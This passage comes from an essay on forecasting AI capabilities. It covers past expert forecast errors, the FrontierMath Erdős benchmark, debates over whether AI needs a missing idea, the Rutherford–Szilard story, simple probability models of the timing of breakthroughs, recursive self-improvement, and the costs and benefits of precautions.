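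Some forecasts are out of date when people make them. In another of the institute's studies, experts in biology and biosecurity predicted when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Their median answer was after 2030, but when researchers ran the test in 2025, OpenAI's o3 already matched the team. The experts didn't know what current AI could do, and they would have learned more from using o3 for a day than from a better theory of progress.

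Professional forecasters erred in both directions in a 2021 contest organised by Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley. They predicted that the best model would score 12.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50.3 per cent. They also predicted that image classifiers would correctly label 70.4 per cent of pictures subtly altered to fool them, but the classifiers labelled only 66.6 per cent correctly. The mathematics error was much larger. Models had scored about 7 per cent when that benchmark appeared, so forecasters had little to extrapolate from.

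Forecasts of AI's effects, as opposed to its capabilities, have also been too early. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and concluded that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Software has become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still need radiologists, who also do other work and are responsible for the results.

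Users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, have forecast when a "weakly general" AI system will exist. Their median answer was about 2042 in early 2022 and about 2026 by the spring of 2023, after GPT-4 was released. It later moved back by a year or two. A forecaster who expects to bring her date forward next year should bring it forward today, so a calibrated forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable. The sixteen-year change in little more than a year suggests that the earlier forecasters had given far too little weight to the possibility of something like GPT-4, although one large revision doesn't prove they made a mistake.

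Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a type of Turing test, do well on a test of common sense and on a school mathematics exam, and learn to explore every room of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A company could build an extremely capable system and never have it play the game, so forecasters have to predict what developers will try as well as what they could do.

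### Which open problems will fall

Unsolved mathematics clearly shows the difference between predicting that breakthroughs will happen and predicting which ones will. When Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project launched an earlier collection of open problems, it predicted that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. This was correct but not very bold, since AI had already solved a few minor ones, and the prediction didn't cover which problems would be next.

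The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 of them, which Bloom chose for their interest and apparent difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Five models each had one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

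Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports Epoch's further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets. These brought Astra's total to five problems, at a cost of more than $220,000. Epoch concluded on 1 September that mathematical breakthroughs by AI were "real but still fairly uncommon". Bloom roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

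Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved eight weeks later, by 29 October, counting solutions by both humans and machines. Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. So even the number of solved problems was hard to predict, and a forecaster who relied on Bloom's estimate or the September results would probably have guessed too low.

Predicting which problems would be solved was far harder than predicting how many. A forecaster who gave equal probability to every total from 0 to 68 would have a surprisal of 6.1 bits at the actual total of 17. If she also had no idea which problems were easier, learning which 17 had been solved would add about 52 bits.

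She might have done better by asking an expert, but Bloom had picked all 68 problems because they looked hard. Astra could already solve some of them before anyone ran it, but nobody knew which until it tried. It solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four. Across the five problems it solved at least once, it succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. On the other 63, it made 172 attempts and never succeeded. If luck had mattered most, the successes would have been spread across more problems.

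A model could fail these tests on a problem it was able to solve, because it had to write its proof in Lean as well as find it. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture about distances was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. The extra work of writing proofs in Lean may explain part of the gap between Astra's five solutions and the 17 known by the end of October.

It also matters that Bloom chose the problems before anyone had solved them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Each result is more impressive than most benchmark scores, but OpenAI selected them after its model had succeeded, so the failures are left out, as they are in Merton's list of multiples. Epoch's list includes failures, but in August a forecaster using it still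 had hardly any way to tell which of the 68 problems a model could solve, other than paying for a model to try them.

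## Forecasting AI when a needed idea may be missing

Some people think that human-level AI depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Unlike the Erdős problems on Epoch's list, that idea can't be written down in advance. If they are right, test scores could rise for years without AI reaching human level, and AI could then reach it quickly once somebody has the idea.

### What might be missing

Deutsch calls it prophecy to claim knowledge of ideas that don't exist yet, but he is sure that AI needs one. He made the case in an essay for *Aeon* magazine in 2012, which Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* summarises. His reasoning has five steps:

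1. The laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain, so a computer could think as people do.
2. People differ from existing programs because they can create new explanations.
3. Nobody understands how people do this.
4. Nobody can program what nobody understands.
5. So human-level AI has to wait for a new theory of creativity.

Deutsch (2019) supports step 2 by pointing out that Bayesian updating can choose among guesses but can't produce a new one. For example, the food inspector couldn't use it to favor contaminated test strips as an explanation until she had thought of them. Language models do produce guesses, but it is disputed whether any of those guesses are new explanations.

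Trained systems are a problem for step 4, because developers write the procedure that trains a language model but can't explain most of what the model learns to do. Natural selection also produced human creativity without any understanding of it. Deutsch could reply that natural selection took billions of years, so nobody should expect to produce creativity by accident in a data centre. In that case, a theory of creativity would be a useful shortcut but not a requirement.

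The essay claimed that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. Readers disagreed even then, and one cited probabilistic graphical models as an important advance in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Higher test scores since 2012 wouldn't change Deutsch's mind. As One Percent Rule's *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* explains, he thinks nobody can tell from a program's behaviour how much of its knowledge it created and how much it was given. According to The Decoder, he looks instead for a system with a story of its own, in which it chose what mattered to it. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked whether a future GPT-8 would qualify if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem, Deutsch said it would.

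Someone forecasting AI capabilities can set aside much of this dispute. An AI system might do most paid work without creating explanations in Deutsch's sense. If so, the missing idea would delay AI that can create such explanations, but not the economic effects of AI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks developers will never reach human-level intelligence by scaling up language models. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate, as in the 50-step task. If each word has a small chance of taking an answer off course, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong unless the model corrects its own mistakes. This argument now looks weak, because models complete tasks that take people many hours.

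LeCun's argument about data has held up better. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through her eyes as the largest language models were trained on, and text leaves out much of what she learns about the physical world. Like Zahavy, LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model. He published an outline of one in 2022, so his idea isn't missing in the way that Deutsch's is. Nobody knows whether it will work, but a forecaster can estimate the probability that it will.

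### Scale and small improvements

The opposing claim is that bigger models and many small improvements will be enough. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives the usual historical support. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that used more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. (Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right general method.)

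Small improvements can add up. In one public contest, programmers try to train NanoGPT, a small language model, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 steps made the training 33 times faster, an average of 4.4 per cent per step. Two of the most active contributors said that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. But the contest rewards only speed, so it can't show whether such steps would add up to an ability that no model has.

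Supporters of scale accept that AI needs new ideas. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was a new idea in 2017, and training models to reason was another. These supporters expect the remaining ideas to be about as big as those researchers find every year or two. Deutsch expects at least one to be much bigger. Yet he ended his essay by saying that a single idea might be all that was missing, although it would have to be one of the best ever.

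### One large insight or many small ones

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project coming last. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) contrast this with the view that the mind is a collection of specialized tricks. They argue that human-level AI will probably come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, if intelligence follows from a few simple principles, but that progress will be gradual if intelligence is a collection of tricks.

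They thought the evidence weakly favoured simple principles. Larger brains are associated with greater intelligence among humans and rats and across species, which suggests that adding more of the same tissue can increase intelligence. Complex learning also evolved separately in primates, elephants, crows, parrots, and octopuses and their relatives.

Events since then have matched half of each forecast. The basic design of a language model is simple and general, but its abilities improved gradually as developers added computing power. A simple principle leads to a sudden arrival only if it works as soon as somebody thinks of it.

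In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated a related question, whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't radically increase the productivity of the team, which lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that besides a few key insights, a tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

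Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He and Hanson agreed that the more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, the further the best competitor can get ahead of the others. Hanson called this principle lumpy design.

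The number of insights AI needs also affects how well anyone can predict the date. Suppose it needs one insight, which is equally likely to arrive at any moment until it does, and the average wait is twenty years. There is a 22 per cent chance that it arrives within five years and a 14 per cent chance that it takes more than forty. Now suppose AI needs 100 insights, which arrive independently at an average of five a year. The average wait for all of them is still twenty years, but about 95 per cent of the time it will be between sixteen and twenty-four years.

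After ten years, a forecaster who can count the small insights will have seen about fifty and will expect to wait ten more years. Someone still waiting for the single insight will have seen nothing and will still expect to wait twenty more years. A reader of Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Just before the roll that succeeds, the player is still right to expect to need an average of twenty more rolls.

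### Rutherford and Szilard

The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave the most famous example of an expert dismissing a breakthrough just before it happened. He spoke in Leicester on 11 September 1933, according to Today in Science History. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the next day's *Times*, which reported that he dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". On 16 September, *Nature* called such hopes "the merest moonshine".

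In the *Times* report, Rutherford was discussing protons striking atoms. He was right about that, because an accelerator uses far more energy than the few successful collisions release. The historian John Jenkin argues, in an article described by Backreaction, that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and played down atomic energy to postpone a terrible weapon. If so, he didn't say publicly what he expected.

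Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read the report in London. While crossing Southampton Row, he realised that a chain reaction might be possible if some element released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. If each absorbed neutron released two, a single neutron would become more than 10²⁴ after 80 rounds.

Many accounts say that Szilard had the idea the day after Rutherford's speech. According to BBC's *A Point of View*, he sometimes said it came to him on 12 September, as soon as he read the report, and sometimes that it came in early October, after weeks of worrying about the problem. American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* says the *Times* article had briefly mentioned using neutrons to transmute nuclei, so part of the idea was already in print.

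Szilard still didn't know which element would work. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he considered beryllium and iodine but lacked the money for a systematic search. He patented the chain reaction in 1934, though the historian Alex Wellerstein, cited by the Nuclear Museum, judged parts of the patent wrong. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find evidence of uranium fission until December 1938, and the first chain reaction took place in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A forecaster who read the patent in 1934 could have known that a chain reaction needed an element with the right property, but not whether one existed.

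### Why the example proves neither "far off" nor "soon"

In 2017 Yudkowsky cited Rutherford alongside two other cases. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he led the experiment that did it. Yudkowsky concluded that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people closest to them.

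Neither forecast was as bad as it sounds. We know of Wright's remark because he repeated it in a 1908 speech, when it made a good story. If he meant that flight had an even chance of arriving within fifty years, and we assume a constant rate, he gave it about a 3 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 1903, a surprisal of 5 bits. Fermi's figure probably comes from a conversation in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), in which Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked what he meant, said 10 per cent. That gives a surprisal of 3.3 bits. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them happen.

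The more serious objection is that Yudkowsky selected these cases because the experts were wrong. If perfectly calibrated experts gave each of 1,000 technologies a 3 per cent chance of arriving within about two years, about thirty would arrive, and a writer could cite only those thirty as expert failures. Experts have also made the opposite error of predicting AI too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) on MetaFilter remarked that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land, and not as a map.

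This objection defeats Yudkowsky's claim that such surprises happen "very often", because he doesn't say how often experts were right. It doesn't refute his narrower claim that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty, since he accepts that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes correct.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts say "I don't see how to do it" 95 per cent of the time when a breakthrough is decades away, and 80 per cent of the time when it is less than two years away. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it was less than two years away should lower that to about 9 per cent on hearing an expert say this. The remark is therefore very weak evidence that AI is far off. It is not evidence that AI is near, although some readers of Yudkowsky's examples might infer that it is.

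### A model with two possible rates

Unlike the player with the die, a forecaster of AI doesn't know the chance of success on each try. Suppose she gives equal odds to the missing idea arriving at a rate of 0.02 or 0.2 a year, so the average wait is either fifty years or five. At a constant rate r, the chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−rt).

| | Rate 0.02 | Rate 0.2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
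| Chance within ten years | 18% | 86% | 52% |
| Probability of this rate after ten years without the idea | 86% | 14% | – |
| Chance within the next ten years | 18% | 86% | 28% |

The combined chance in the first row is the average of the other two. If ten years pass without the idea, she should suspect the slow rate, because under the fast rate there was an 86 per cent chance that the idea would have arrived by then. She lowers her forecast for the next ten years to 28 per cent. The MetaFilter reader was right that a long wait is evidence, but it is evidence about which rate is correct, and it never reduces the ten-year chance below 18 per cent.

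This model should count attempts instead of years, as the urn model does. A few hundred people worked on AI in the 1960s, and a large share of all the attempts ever made are recent. If every year counted equally, seventy years of AI research without the idea would practically rule out the fast rate.

Asking experts for the rate doesn't help much. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which some AI researchers gave an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable within 121 years. Others were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance that this would happen within 44 years. These answers correspond to constant rates of about 0.006 and 0.016 per year, so a change of wording nearly tripled the rate. One commenter suggests that the first group gave later dates because they had already been asked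 about a series of easier occupations.

The model also assumes that an idea is missing. Suppose another forecaster thinks that none is, and gives scale and small improvements a 60 per cent chance of producing human-level AI within ten years. If human-level AI would quickly follow the discovery of a missing idea, this forecast is close to the model's, despite the complete disagreement about what AI needs. Two forecasters who agree that an idea is missing but choose different rates could be as far apart as 18 and 86 per cent.

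### When AI does the research

More people searching for the idea should raise the rate. If the rate doubled in both cases, to 0.04 and 0.4, the chance within ten years would rise from 52 to 66 per cent. AI could much more than double the effort. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. If that meant a hundred times the effort, and the rate rose in proportion, a rate of 0.02 would become 2 and the average wait would be six months.

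But copies of one model aren't independent researchers. Thirty scientists with a 10 per cent chance each had a 96 per cent chance that at least one would succeed only because their chances were independent. If thirty copies all succeed or all fail together, their combined chance is still 10 per cent. Astra's repeated attempts at the Erdős problems looked more like this, since its successes were concentrated on the same few problems.

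Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI's contribution to research would keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The economists estimate the strength of this loop in three steps:

1. Algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient raise a model's score on the Epoch index by about 0.065 points.
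2. In the long run, 1 per cent more research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient.
3. So the loop sustains an acceleration if 0.065 points of capability add more than 1 per cent to research effort, or if one point adds about 15 per cent.

They put the recent figure at about 9 per cent for each point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, and 9 per cent compounded over 16 points gives about a fourfold gain. Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high. They also think each extra point is contributing more than the last, so the loop could be stronger today than the average suggests. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the economists write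 that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He compares how much a gain in capability raises research productivity with how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the first is larger, each gain leads to bigger ones. In his basic model, adding researchers or computers speeds up progress without changing that comparison, so fast progress alone doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold.

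Neither model predicts when a missing idea will arrive, because both treat progress as smooth. The loop may also speed up the wrong kind of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, and notes that many observers think they pick only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that agents will improve algorithms in ways that benchmarks can measure but remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings.

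One missing idea could limit overall progress even if AI improves everything else. Suppose half the computation in a training run goes to a part that AI can improve, and half to a part that nobody can improve without the idea. Even if AI eliminated the first half, training would become only twice as efficient. Burtsev also finds that the loop weakens as researchers exhaust one approach, and that a major scientific advance could revive it.

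AI's judgement about research may be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than starting one that nobody has thought of.

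### Planning without a date

A government may know how long its preparations take even if it doesn't know what the idea will be or when it will come. With the two possible rates, the idea has a 36 per cent chance of arriving within five years. If a government needs five years to train inspectors and pass laws, and waits until somebody has the idea to start, it will be ready in time only if the idea takes at least five years to have an effect.

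It took nine years to get from Szilard's idea to a chain reaction and twelve to get to a bomb, partly because the United States had to build enormous factories to make the fissile material. AI companies have already built their data centres. Deutsch wrote in 2011 that once we understand creativity, programming it "will not be difficult". If he is right, the warning time could be much shorter than it was for nuclear weapons.

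Planners can also prepare for a technology's effects without knowing its design. By 1934, Szilard foresaw that a chain reaction could be used as an explosive, before anyone knew which element would sustain one. He offered his patent to the British War Office to keep it secret, and AI Impacts reports that he had it accepted by 1936. Similarly, a law can apply to any AI system that passes a stated test of capability, whatever ideas its developers used. Such a law works only if the test measures the right capability and takes place before the harm.

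Whether to pay for preparations now depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. When Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent, his colleague Isidor Rabi replied that this was not a remote possibility if people might die of it. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the exchange. Rabi's point is about expected cost. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than p × L × f, where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, and f is the fraction of that loss the precaution would prevent. For example, a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a tenth of a loss of 100 is worth taking if p is above 10 per cent. In the two-rate model, the chance within ten years is at least 18 per cent, so people who disagree tenfold about the rate could still agree to take this precaution.

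Critics of precaution can dispute each term. The fraction f is hard to estimate for an idea nobody has had. If Britain had restricted beryllium sales in response to Szilard's patent, the restriction would have done nothing to prevent a uranium bomb. Safety methods designed for language models might be equally useless if LeCun is right that human-level AI will work in some other way. This is a good reason to prefer measures that don't depend on the design, such as training inspectors or securing data centres.

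If a planner can make the loss L as large as she likes, the formula will justify almost any precaution, even opposite ones, however unlikely the danger. One government could use it to justify pausing AI research in case the missing idea is dangerous, and another could use it to justify speeding up research in case a rival has the idea first.

Precautions can also do harm beyond the money spent on them. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch objects to a rule of avoiding everything not known to be safe, because people have escaped past dangers by acquiring new knowledge, which the rule would prevent. For example, a halt to AI research would delay medical discoveries. His objection is much weaker against safety research, which also produces knowledge.

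Finally, a precaution may need the cooperation of people who see no reason for it. In early 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing their work on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris declined, and that spring it published its measurements of how many neutrons uranium releases.
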